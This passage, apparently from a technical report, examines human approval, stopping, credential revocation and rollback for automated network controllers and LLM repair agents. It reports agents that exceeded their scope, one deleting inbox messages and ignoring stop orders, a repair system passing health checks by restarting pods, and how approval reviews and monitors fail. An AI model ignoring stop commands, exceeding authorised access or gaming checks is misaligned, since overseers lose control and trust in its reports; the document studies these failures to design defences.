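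The traffic weighting is also a problem because an equivalent score for a mobile network would give very little weight to the valley's only cell, which hardly anyone uses at night. A person should therefore approve some actions whatever their score, starting with any that would remove the last coverage from an inhabited area. Software practitioners already think partly in such categories. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to AI agents. The practitioners were generally comfortable with limited, low-risk access but were stricter about destructive actions, privileged access, sensitive data and anything outside the task.

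Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a small application with five kinds of fault, each repeated 100 times.

| | Recovered within five minutes | Healthy services damaged | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acting directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 0% |
| Same model, limited to the five types of repair | 78.0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 35.0% |

Restricting the model to five types of repair accounted for more than half of the reduction in damage, and any operator could apply that restriction without the formula. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but it raised the share of actions sent to a person from 5% to 80% and lowered recovery from 94% to 65%.

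The paper doesn't describe any human reviewers, and its recovery times are too short to include human review. GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer on average than the same model without the simulation, and the simulation took 8.2 seconds. If a third of the repairs had waited two minutes for a person, the average would have risen by about 40 seconds. The ablation results are also hard to reconcile with the threshold results, because lowering the threshold improved recovery, yet removing the gate reduced it by 14 to 20 percentage points. The experiment is decent evidence for simulating repairs before running them, but it provides little evidence about human approval.

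### How many decisions a person can make

An engineer who needs two minutes to understand and decide on a change can handle 240 changes in an eight-hour shift without breaks. A control loop that makes a change every second makes 28,800 in that time, so approving all of them would take 120 engineers.

Fault repair is more manageable. Indosat's 126,000 anomalies a month come to about 1,400 per shift, which six engineers could handle if each anomaly led to one proposed change. But faults tend to arrive in bursts. If a storm produces 240 proposals in an hour, one engineer needs a whole shift to clear them, and by then most are out of date.

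Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, expect this mismatch to grow because a company can add agents much faster than it can add people who can judge their work. They suggest "verification backpressure", which in a network could mean that agents stop proposing changes when too many are waiting for review. Without that limit, a tired engineer might deal with the backlog by approving changes faster. Wang and Liu present their framework as a theory that still needs testing.

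An operator can also ask people to approve something larger than a single action. The table shows three approaches applied to the loop that acts every second. The numbers of plans and exceptions are invented.

| The person approves | Work in one shift | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | 28,800 decisions, or 960 hours | Almost anything, once the reviewer stops reading |
| A plan for each hour | 8 decisions, or 16 minutes | A wrong detail in a single step |
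| A policy with limits, plus exceptions (0.5% of actions) | 144 decisions, or 4.8 hours | Harm that stays within the limits |

For one engineer to keep up under the third approach, fewer than one action in 120 can be an exception.

People appear to scrutinize plans more than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent rejected 39% of its plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of that difference probably reflects taste, because people can dislike a harmless plan. Still, an unintended optimum is easier to notice in a plan. An operator who reads "drain A until further notice" is more likely to ask what happens in the evening than one who reads "set cost to 1,000".

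*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in one of the commands that carry it out. If the plan is to drain A and the agent drains C, the town still has a problem even though the approval was sound. Software can catch that kind of mistake by comparing each command with the approved plan.

For fast loops, operators can only supervise a policy within limits. They exercise most of their judgement when setting those limits, while there is time to think, but nobody reviews an action that stays inside them. A slower controller can combine all three approaches. For example, an operator might approve a maintenance plan in advance, let the software carry out the routine steps within limits, and require separate approval for taking a link out of service.

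### How well people supervise

Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument against relying on a human supervisor in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where automation left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed. She cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

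Bainbridge also argued that a person can't check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer uses more information and works faster, and can judge only whether the decisions are "acceptable". That could be enough to catch an unintended optimum, because the controller's calculation is correct and only the result is unacceptable. An engineer can object to cutting off a valley without redoing the calculation, but only if they can see that this is the result, and automation can hide it. Bainbridge warned that a controller can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until the problem is too large to control. A network controller that keeps moving traffic around a slowly failing link would hide the failure in the same way.

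Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking, suggests that people often judge that output by the wrong signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Too little trust can also cause problems. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

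In a recent experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. At two minutes per decision, an engineer would reach the fiftieth request after 100 minutes.

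Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these results to justify making that reviewer the default. Engineers responsible for a live network might do better than the testers, who had nothing of their own at risk. The test commands were also obviously dangerous, so the results don't show whether a human or automated reviewer would notice a routine-looking command that turns off the wrong cell. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

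Noticing a doubtful action isn't always enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The participants worked under one of three arrangements:

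- One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the seven. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.
- A second group saw only the actions that a language model had flagged. The model flagged all seven, but participants blocked just 53.9% of them.
- A third group first wrote rules that allowed, prohibited or required a question about four types of action, such as spending money. They blocked about 40%.

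The rules had so little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far. Participants in all three groups still reported a strong sense of control.

These percentages should be interpreted carefully. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the request but was not a serious mistake. Yan also recruited some of the third group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. The finding about "ask" matters most for operators. A rule to "ask before removing a valley's only coverage" leaves the decision to whoever is on duty, possibly at 3 a.m. during a storm. If the answer should always be no, the rule should forbid the action instead of requiring approval.

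Reviewers who make an effort can fail too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people, participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Operators therefore can't tell whether a review worked from the reviewer's confidence or the number of checks.

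None of these recent experiments took place in a network operations centre. Trained engineers who know their network may catch more errors, but Bainbridge's argument applies fully to them because it was about trained operators.

### What a reviewer has to see

An engineer will probably approve an unintended optimum if the request shows only the figures the controller optimised. The table uses invented numbers to compare such a request with a more useful one for the valley's cell.

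| | Based on the controller's KPIs | What the reviewer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Put cell 4417 to sleep from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. | Switch off the only cell that covers the valley |
| Result | Energy down 2%, dropped-call rate down from 0.31% to 0.30% | Calls connected in the valley at night: down from 14 to 0 |
| People affected | Not shown | 180 phones lose all service, including emergency calls |
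| Alternative | Not shown | Cell 4402 saves almost as much, and its neighbours cover the area |
| Reversal | The cell can wake within minutes | A missed emergency call can't be undone |

The count of connected calls, which falls to zero in the valley, is the easiest addition and possibly the most useful. A figure can improve because the bad cases have dropped out of it, as with the ten blocked flows, so a request should always show how many cases each figure covers.

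Approval requests often describe commands instead of their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without review, and in 31 the request was uninformative. A short command can start a script that does almost anything, so reading the command carefully doesn't show what it will do. A network engineer who sees "OSPF cost 10 → 1,000" can see what will change, but still has to work out that B and C will be overloaded by the evening.

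In user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they had to read a long record of an agent's steps. It makes more sense to point out the few choices that matter. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors can find consequential choices that the agent didn't show the user, including assumptions it made when its instructions were incomplete, and locate the supporting evidence. For link A, such a monitor should report that the agent assumed noon traffic would last all day.

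The request should also state what is unknown. If no traffic forecast is available for the evening, an engineer who reads "B and C at 60%" may not realise that the figures are only current. Bilal and colleagues recommend that software enforce fixed stopping rules, so that an agent hands the case to a person when required evidence is missing, a check fails or its measurements keep conflicting.

The agent shouldn't write its own approval request. If it learns from approvals, describing a proposed change persuasively becomes another way to score well. Separate software can calculate the change's effects from network records, so that the agent fills in only a field for its reasons.

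The answers an engineer can give to an approval request also matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who changes the parameters or adds information before the action runs. For link A, an engineer could approve the drain but limit it to half an hour. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. An engineer who refuses to drain A in the evening also wants to rule out shutting it down, because that would have the same effect on B and C.

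Reviewers who check a change afterwards need evidence from the network itself. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) points out that a log showing the agent sent the right commands doesn't prove that distant equipment responded as intended. In its experiments on live routing networks, checks of the network's state after the change could confirm successes that the command records alone couldn't.

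### Four ways to stop a controller

Suppose an engineer discovers that the controller has put the valley's cell to sleep. The engineer can intervene in four basic ways, each of which leaves the network in a different state.

A pause stops the controller from making new decisions but leaves the network as it is. The valley still has no service, and the cells the controller would have woken at 5 a.m. stay asleep into the morning rush. A pause can also interrupt a change halfway. If the controller has drained A to adjust its settings, pausing before the last step leaves the town with two links. Pausing works best when the present state is safe and the engineer only needs time to think.

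Freezing the network in its last good state goes further. The system restores an earlier configuration, which requires a way to undo the changes already made, and then blocks new ones. The operator has to choose a state that will keep working, since a configuration that worked well at 2 a.m. may fail at noon. For cell sleep, a safe choice is to keep every cell awake, which wastes some electricity but doesn't cut anyone off.

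Manual control gives decisions back to people, as the staff of Google's data centres could do with the cooling. People can't make a decision every second, so in practice this means running the network with simpler settings that need few adjustments. Taking over also takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automated controller in an emergency gets no such preparation, and may not have done the work by hand for years. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators may need more training as the automation improves, because they get less practice on the job.

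Revoking a controller's credentials makes the equipment reject its commands. This doesn't repair anything, and a controller that loses access halfway through a change can't finish or undo it. Engineers also need to close open sessions and find out whether the controller has passed its access on to other agents. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which an agent can do only what every agent above it in the chain of delegation is also allowed to do, so removing a right from the top agent removes it from every agent below.

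Tallam's design also allows milder interventions, such as narrowing an agent's permissions, changing the details of a command or delaying it until a condition holds. For example, an engineer could withdraw a controller's permission to put cells to sleep but still let it adjust antennas. Tallam has tested the core of the decision software, but not the complete system with live agents.

Stopping an agent must not depend on its cooperation, which gives cutting its credentials an advantage over telling it to stop. Yan recounts the case of a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. In 2026, several AI agents exceeded their authorised scope. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* says one of them accessed an Australian government portal after a refusal.

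If the controller might not respond to commands, the engineer should revoke its write access before restoring a safe state. Otherwise, the controller could undo the repair within seconds. It can usually keep read access, so that its measurements and logs remain available.

A person is also too slow to be the only safeguard. If an engineer takes two minutes to decide, a control loop that acts every second makes another 120 changes in that time. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown suitable only when a process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. She thought that faster failures need a reliable automatic response. In a network, a runtime guard can stop the controller first and then call an engineer. According to TelecomTV, a team from Infosys demonstrated similar software at a TM Forum hackathon in October 2026. It stopped simulated network operations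 when they crossed preset limits and passed the decision to a person.

### When the network itself is down

All of these interventions fail if the engineer can't reach the equipment. Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows how that can happen. According to Facebook (2021), someone doing routine maintenance issued a command to assess the available capacity of its backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone instead. An audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug.

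An automatic safeguard then made recovery harder. Facebook's DNS servers stop announcing themselves to the internet if they can't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one location has a bad connection, because traffic can go to another. But when the whole backbone went down, every location failed this check and stopped its announcements, so nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

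Engineers had lost their normal access to the data centres, and the loss of DNS broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. Facebook also had out-of-band access, a route to the equipment that shouldn't depend on the network being managed, but that was down too, and the company doesn't explain why. It had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them and the hardware was difficult to modify even in person.

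The command was a mistake or a fault, not an unintended optimum. An optimiser with permission to change the backbone could cut off its operators in the same way, though, and the means of recovery would be the same. For an override to work during such an outage, the operator needs several things that don't depend on its own network:

- A connection to the most important equipment, for example through another company's mobile network or a satellite link. A backup line that shares a duct with the main one, or uses the operator's own mobile network, can fail at the same time.
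- Addresses that work without DNS, stored where engineers can read them offline.
- A way to log in when the central login server is unreachable, such as sealed emergency accounts on the equipment itself.
- A way for engineers to contact one another. A telecom operator's staff may all have phones on the network that has just failed.
- Physical access, including doors that open when the badge system is offline and people close enough to get there.

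The off switch needs the same independence. A central server that revokes the controller's credentials may be unable to reach the routers during an outage, while software on those routers continues to act. Credentials that expire unless the server renews them every ten minutes would stop that software without contact. They would also stop it when it could have repaired the fault, so this method works only where the equipment can run safely without its controller.

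After operators regain access, they still have to restore service. Facebook's data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and switching everything on at once could have overloaded electrical systems and caused new crashes. The engineers brought services back gradually, drawing on "storm" drills in which the company deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, though they had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone.

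Emergency access also gives attackers another way in. Facebook concluded that tighter everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That choice is defensible for a social network, but people may be unable to call an ambulance while a telecom operator's engineers are locked out. Telecom operators therefore have more reason to pay for a second access route and to secure it as carefully as the first.

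## Rolling back a change

Once engineers can reach the equipment, the quickest repair is often to restore the old settings. A rollback needs a saved copy of those settings and a signal that something is wrong. The signal is usually harder to get, because an unintended optimum scores well on the measurements the controller was given.

### Snapshots and versioned commits

An engineer can save a snapshot by hand before a risky change. Extreme Networks' *Configuring rollback* describes named checkpoints for this purpose. Many devices also keep a history automatically. According to Cisco's *Managing Configuration History and Rollback*, the company's router software saves a numbered record of what changed in each commit, the step that puts a set of edits into force. An engineer can choose a number and return to the state at that point.

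The software keeps the 100 most recent records. A controller that commits a change every five minutes replaces all of them in eight hours and twenty minutes, so the record of a harmful change made at 10 p.m. is gone by 8 a.m. Operators whose controllers commit changes this often need copies of the records stored elsewhere.

A rollback can fail or undo more than intended. On Cisco routers, it fails if the saved configuration is incompatible with the current software. IP Infusion's *commit-rollback* warns that the command removes every configuration made after the chosen commit, so undoing Monday's routing change would also undo a security fix made on Tuesday.

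### Confirmed commit

With a confirmed commit, the device itself undoes a change unless someone confirms it in time. The mechanism belongs to NETCONF, a standard protocol through which software configures network devices. Enns (2011), in *RFC 6241 NETCONF Protocol*, specifies how it works:

1. The controller edits a draft, called the candidate configuration, while the device keeps running on the old one.
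2. The controller sends a commit marked "confirmed". The device puts the draft into force and starts a timer, by default 600 seconds.
3. If the controller sends an ordinary commit before the timer runs out, the change becomes permanent.
4. If no such commit arrives, the device restores the configuration it had before.

The device also reverts if it reboots or if the controller's session ends early. If the controller attaches a token to the change, the device does not revert when the session ends, and another session can confirm the change later. The controller can also cancel the change without waiting for the timer.

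Confirmed commits are mainly for recovering from lockouts. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* explains that if a change cuts off management access, the device reverts it automatically after the deadline, so the engineer doesn't need a working connection to undo it.

If a second controller changes the same device during the ten minutes, reverting the first change may also remove the second. Enns strongly recommends locking the configuration beforehand, but the second controller then has to wait.

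The standard is also unclear about what happens if nobody confirms a series of confirmed commits. In an example from the protocol's mailing list, *Confirmed commit* (2013), one confirmed commit sets a value to 20 and another sets it to 30 before the first timer runs out. It is unclear whether the device should then go back to 20 or to the state before both commits. Hedeland, in *[Errata Held for Document Update] RFC6241 (3821)*, quotes a proposed correction that refers to the state before the whole sequence. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013) lists the correction as held for a future update, so it isn't part of the published standard. Operators who rely on repeated confirmed commits should test what their equipment does.

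### Ten minutes is too short for radio KPIs

Suppose a controller lowers a cell's transmit power at 10:02, using a confirmed commit with the default timer. The cell reports its KPIs every 15 minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | The new setting takes effect and the timer starts. |
| 10:03 | The controller checks that it can still reach the base station. |
| 10:11 | The controller confirms the change, one minute before the deadline. |
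| 10:15 | The first KPI report arrives. It covers two minutes of the old setting and 13 of the new one. |
| 10:30 | The first report that covers only the new setting arrives. |

The controller confirmed the change before it had any evidence of the effect on calls. If the change were made at 10:08, the first report would arrive three minutes before the deadline, but it would cover eight minutes of the old setting and seven of the new one, which could hide the damage.

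To base the confirmation on KPIs, the timer has to last at least

(n + 1) × P + D + R

Here P is the reporting period, n the number of complete reports the operator wants, D the delay before a report arrives, and R the time needed to decide. The extra period covers the wait for the next full reporting period to begin. With four reports, 15-minute periods, and five minutes each for delay and decision, the timer must last 85 minutes.

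On Juniper devices, software can postpone the rollback deadline by repeating the confirmed commit, and the timer can run for up to 4,294,967,295 seconds, or about 136 years. The KPI monitor could extend the deadline a little each time it found no problem. If the monitor crashed, the extensions would stop and the device would revert to its previous configuration.

A long timer has drawbacks. A reboot an hour after the change would still undo it, and a lock would keep other controllers out for the whole 85 minutes. For routine changes, it may be better to confirm within ten minutes, once access is certain, and have separate software monitor the KPIs. That software needs a working connection to roll back a change, so changes that could break the connection later should keep the long timer.

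### Setting the trigger

Software that rolls back on a KPI threshold works in four steps:

1. It saves the configuration and records what is normal, preferably from similar cells that keep the old setting. Otherwise the evening rush could look like damage.
2. It waits for the agreed number of complete reports after the change.
3. It compares them with the threshold.
4. If the KPI has crossed the threshold, it restores the configuration, stops the controller from repeating the change and notifies an engineer.

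The threshold has to distinguish harmful changes from random variation in dropped calls. Suppose a cell handles 1,000 calls per quarter-hour and normally drops five of them (0.5%). A harmful change doubles that to ten. The operator makes 200 changes a day, four of them harmful, and the software checks each change once. Every rollback drops ten calls because phones have to reconnect. If the check misses a harmful change, engineers find it a day later, after 480 additional dropped calls.

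| Observation window | Roll back at | Harmless changes rolled back | Harmful changes caught | Calls lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 dropped calls | 13% | 78% | about 730 |
| 15 minutes | 10 dropped calls | 3.2% | 54% | about 970 |
| 1 hour | 30 dropped calls | 2.2% | 96% | about 240 |

The one-hour window is best here, even though it leaves harmful changes in place for longer. With a 15-minute window, the best threshold depends on how many calls are lost in each needless rollback. If ten are lost, the threshold of eight is better, although it causes 26 needless rollbacks a day. If 50 are lost, the threshold of ten is better, with about 1,300 lost calls a day compared with 1,900 for the threshold of eight.

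False alarms also make the operator lose the benefit of good changes. Even with the one-hour window, about half of all rollbacks would reverse a harmless change, because harmless changes are much more common than harmful ones. Engineers who see false alarms every day may start ignoring the alerts.

Repeated checks make false alarms much more frequent. If the software applied the ten-call threshold to every report for a day, a harmless change would have a more than 95% chance of triggering at least one rollback. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, warns against such repeated checks. The paper concerns agents that modify their own prompts and tools, and its evidence is theoretical apart from a statistical simulation, but the warning applies to any KPI. Lonkar recommends setting the criteria before deployment and using either statistical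 methods designed for continuous monitoring or firm operational limits.

An operator can add a firm limit for severe damage. Fewer than one harmless change in 4,000 would by chance be followed by fifteen dropped calls in the first report, so the software could roll back immediately at that count and leave smaller effects to the one-hour check.

A failed test call is a better rollback trigger for quiet cells, which take too long to collect the 4,000 calls in the one-hour window. A cell with 100 calls per quarter-hour would need ten hours, and the valley's cell, with 14 calls a night, would need more than nine months.

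### When the watched KPI improves

Rollback thresholds don't help if the unintended optimum improves the KPI they monitor. For example, when the only cell serving a valley goes to sleep, energy use and the dropped-call rate both fall, so a rollback trigger on either one never fires.

The trigger can also undo an engineer's correction. In the example with ten slow flows, blocking them lowers mean latency from 24.8 to 20 ms, and the software records 20 ms as normal. When an engineer discovers the problem and unblocks the customers, mean latency rises by 24%, the trigger fires, and the software blocks them again. Engineers therefore have to suspend the trigger or give it a new baseline before they correct an unintended optimum.

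Adding measures that the objective leaves out, such as the number of flows that get service, would catch both cases. An operator can also make rollback the default by using a confirmed commit, which undoes a change unless someone confirms it. A KPI trigger, by contrast, keeps the change unless there is evidence of harm. If the confirming software must first complete a test call from the valley, a change that puts the cell to sleep is rolled back because the call fails. Someone still has to choose the right test, but a missing result now leads to a rollback instead of a permanent change. The confirmation must come from software other than the controller, so that the controller doesn't approve its own changes.

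### Undo for LLM agents

An LLM agent that repairs faults may try several remedies before one works, and each failed attempt can leave behind changes that interfere with the next. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a repair system for cloud services in which separate agents detect a fault, diagnose it, repair it and undo each failed repair. Only the repair and undo agents can make changes.

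The safety rule is called transactional non-regression. It relies on a severity score:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive, and a complete crash counts as infinitely severe. Each repair attempt is a transaction, a group of commands that the system either keeps or undoes as a whole:

1. The repair agent records the current state and its severity.
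2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the new value is no higher than the old one, the changes stay.
4. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 30, so the system rolls back the change and the severity returns to 15. Since every completed transaction ends at or below the severity it started from, the severity between transactions can never exceed its initial value.

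The proof assumes that only one agent writes at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that a transaction has a limited length. STRATUS enforces the first assumption with a lock. It supports the second by rejecting commands that cannot be undone or replacing them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult when an application has its own state or interacts with outside systems.

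These assumptions are harder to meet in a telecom network. Engineers and other controllers also make changes, and a lock inside one agent system doesn't stop them. Traffic also changes on its own, so restoring the old settings doesn't bring back the earlier load.

The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. Customers experience the rise in severity from 12 to 18 even if it later falls to 9. The severity score is also another weighted sum, so with equal weights, a repair that clears three alerts and disables one healthy machine reduces the severity by two, and the system keeps it. Draining link A at noon would also pass, since the check runs hours before the overload.

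On benchmarks, undo helped a great deal. With the language model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, compared with 46.2% for the best earlier agent. The researchers then removed parts of the system:

| Version | AIOpsLab problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent started each attempt from the original state. The difference was large, though the sample was small. STRATUS retried at least once in over 80% of the problems and took about 13.5 minutes on average, compared with less than four minutes for the best earlier agent. On a live service, the failed attempts would affect customers.

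The results on ITBench are less convincing. STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but in eight it relied on restarting pods, the loophole that SREGym closed. All the health checks passed, so nothing triggered the undo rule.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, classifies the evidence for STRATUS as benchmark results. Some other operations agents have production results, but according to the review, all of these come from the operators that built the agents, and nobody has independently replicated them.

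### What a rollback can't undo

A controller can restore every setting correctly and still leave damage behind.

| While the change was in force | What restoring the settings doesn't repair | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The controller deleted data. | The data stays deleted. | Restore a backup and re-enter what is missing. |
| Applications wrote new data. | An older copy of the database lacks it. | Merge the two copies. |
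| Calls failed. | Nobody can make those calls at the moment they mattered. | Contact the customers and offer help or compensation. |
| Routes spread to other networks. | Other networks keep using the routes until a withdrawal reaches them. | Withdraw the routes and phone the networks that still use them. |
| Other controllers adapted to the change. | Their settings no longer match the restored ones. | Reverse or adjust the later changes too. |

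New data complicated recovery at GitHub in 2018, when the databases on each coast held writes that the other coast's lacked. More of these effects can accumulate the longer a change is in force, so whether a type of change can be reversed depends partly on how long ago it was made. GuardedAct's reversibility scores are fixed, so they can't reflect what has happened since then.

Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before an agent is allowed to take them, and controlling those actions more strictly. In a network, these should include settings that look harmless but have irreversible consequences, such as sleep mode for the only cell covering a valley.

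### Compensation and the order of repairs

The right-hand column of the table lists compensating actions, which are new actions that offset an effect nobody can undo. If a controller has sent 500 customers a wrong notice of a planned outage, it can't unsend the messages, but it can send a correction. Compensation isn't exact, and it can go wrong like any other action. Someone also has to design it for each type of effect, because a general undo command can't supply the right response to each one, such as an apology for a wrong message.

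When several controllers have acted, the order of repairs matters. In the earlier example of a town with three 100 Gbps links, suppose one controller drains link A at noon. An hour later, a second controller detects that A is idle and lends 80 Gbps of its capacity to a neighbouring town. At the evening peak of 210 Gbps, the network drops 10 Gbps of traffic, as before.

An engineer now restores A's routing cost to its old, correct value, which splits the traffic evenly at 70 Gbps per link. A has only 20 Gbps of capacity left, so the network loses 50 Gbps, five times as much as before the rollback.

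Undoing the changes in the opposite order works better. The engineer first returns A's capacity and then restores its cost, so all 210 Gbps fit. But the neighbouring town may now be using the borrowed capacity, in which case its traffic needs another path before the engineer takes it back.

Reversing every change since noon would be excessive because most of them have nothing to do with link A. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) proposes recording which agent actions depend on which others. If one fails, the software traces the dependent actions and rolls back or replans only those. In the example, it would find the loan of capacity but leave an unrelated password change alone. This works only if the second controller has recorded that it lent the capacity because A was idle.

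### How recovery works in practice

In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) examined public evidence up to 9 November 2026 about recovery in 50 AI agent systems: 26 coding-agent harnesses (the software that runs a language model and carries out its commands), 12 platforms for long-running agents and 12 research systems. Hapuarachchi fixed the method before collecting data and searched for eight recovery mechanisms in each system. He or she graded the evidence on a scale from "not found" through "documented", "demonstrated" and "evaluated" to "exercised", which required an identifiable user's report of the mechanism in a real run.

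Two AI models graded the evidence separately and agreed on 298 of 400 ratings. AI agents resolved the disagreements, and Hapuarachchi then checked every final rating. The table shows five of the eight mechanisms in the 38 harnesses and platforms.

| Mechanism | Systems that at least document it | Systems with a real-use report | Reports of full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 37 | 27 | 1 |
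| Rollback or undo | 34 | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 37 | 22 | 7 |
| Logs used for recovery | 38 | 25 | 7 |
| Compensation of outside effects | 2 | 0 | none |

The study found 128 reports of real use across all eight mechanisms. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial recovery and 45 a failure, while 10 were unclear.

These figures aren't failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 ratings the only evidence from users was GitHub issue reports, which people write when something breaks and rarely when an undo works. Coding agents also differ from network controllers, so the study can't show how often a router's rollback fails. It does show that documentation is weak evidence that recovery works, and it gives examples of what to test.

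The undo command in the coding tool Aider once removed a bad edit along with the user's own uncommitted work. A user of Kilo Code, another coding tool, found that reverting undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. A network rollback can likewise remove an engineer's unrelated change or miss changes that one controller made on behalf of another.

Only two of these products, Langflow and Letta, have anything like compensation, and they only clean up their own records when a later step fails. Compensation for effects on outside systems has been tested in three of the research systems, but Hapuarachchi found no report of anyone using it in operation. A supplier that promises it should therefore be able to demonstrate it on the kinds of change the buyer makes.

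Logs had the best record, with no outright failures, but they don't restore anything by themselves. People used them to find out what had happened and then repaired it.

### When it is better to repair forward

Some engineers object to automatic rollback because it is itself a change to a live network and can cause an outage. The example of the town's links supports their objection. If software restores 2,000 sleeping cells at once, the surge in load may also cause new faults. Facebook's engineers brought services back gradually in 2021 for a similar reason. The old configuration may also contain the fault or security hole that the change was meant to fix.

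Instead of rolling back, an engineer can repair forward, which means leaving the change in place and correcting the problem with a new one. In the town, the engineer could leave A with its remaining 20 Gbps and split the traffic unevenly, with 19 Gbps on A and 95.5 Gbps on each of the other links. No traffic is lost, and the neighbouring town keeps its capacity. Cisco documents an intermediate option for cases where a rollback isn't appropriate, in which an engineer loads the changes saved for an earlier commit, edits them and commits the result as a new configuration.

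Within minutes of a change, rolling back is usually better than repairing the fault with another change, particularly if nobody understands the fault. The old state worked recently, and little depends on the new one yet. A repair requires a correct diagnosis, and a wrong one can add a second fault. Repair becomes more attractive once applications have written new data, other controllers have adapted, or the old configuration no longer fits the software.

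The objection therefore justifies checking a rollback, but is a weak reason to forbid one. Software can run the old configuration through the same reachability and load tests as any other proposal, using current traffic and link capacities. In the town's case, the tests would show that A can no longer carry its share. The check takes time, so an operator could skip it while the confirm timer is running and the configuration is locked, and require it afterwards.

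## Keeping the controls in working order and proving it

A control that passed last year's test, such as a rollback, can fail now because the network, the staff and the software have all changed since. Most controls do nothing on a normal day, so nobody notices when one stops working.

### How controls decay

Bainbridge's point that operators lose skills they no longer use also applies to whole teams. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and the last manual takeover was three years ago, only about half of the team from that time remains.

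Exceptions pile up because each one is reasonable. Suppose an operator forbids changes that push any link above 80% of capacity, then exempts one link for a festival and another until new equipment arrives. If engineers grant three exceptions a month and remove one, 48 are in force after two years, and whoever approves the next probably considers only that one. The controller's access grows in the same way. An engineer gives its account access to another 100 routers for a weekend migration, it succeeds, and nobody has a reason to think about the account again.

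Records fall behind the network even at a careful company. If an operator makes 20 changes a day and enters 99% of them correctly, its digital twin gains 73 errors a year. Some of these errors can disable an invariant. For example, a rule that a village's only cell must stay awake might depend on a list of protected cells from January. In June the operator takes down an old mast, which leaves another village with a single cell. That cell isn't on the list, so the rule doesn't protect it, even though the rule itself is still correct.

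KPIs become less reliable measures of service quality as customers change their habits. The dropped-call rate, for example, covers only ordinary phone calls. If customers switch to calling through apps, the rate can stay low while their app calls keep breaking up.

Suppliers also replace the controller itself. In the KPI benchmark by Li and colleagues, one product family's violation rate more than tripled between versions, so a routine model update can invalidate an earlier test result.

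### A schedule for drills and reviews

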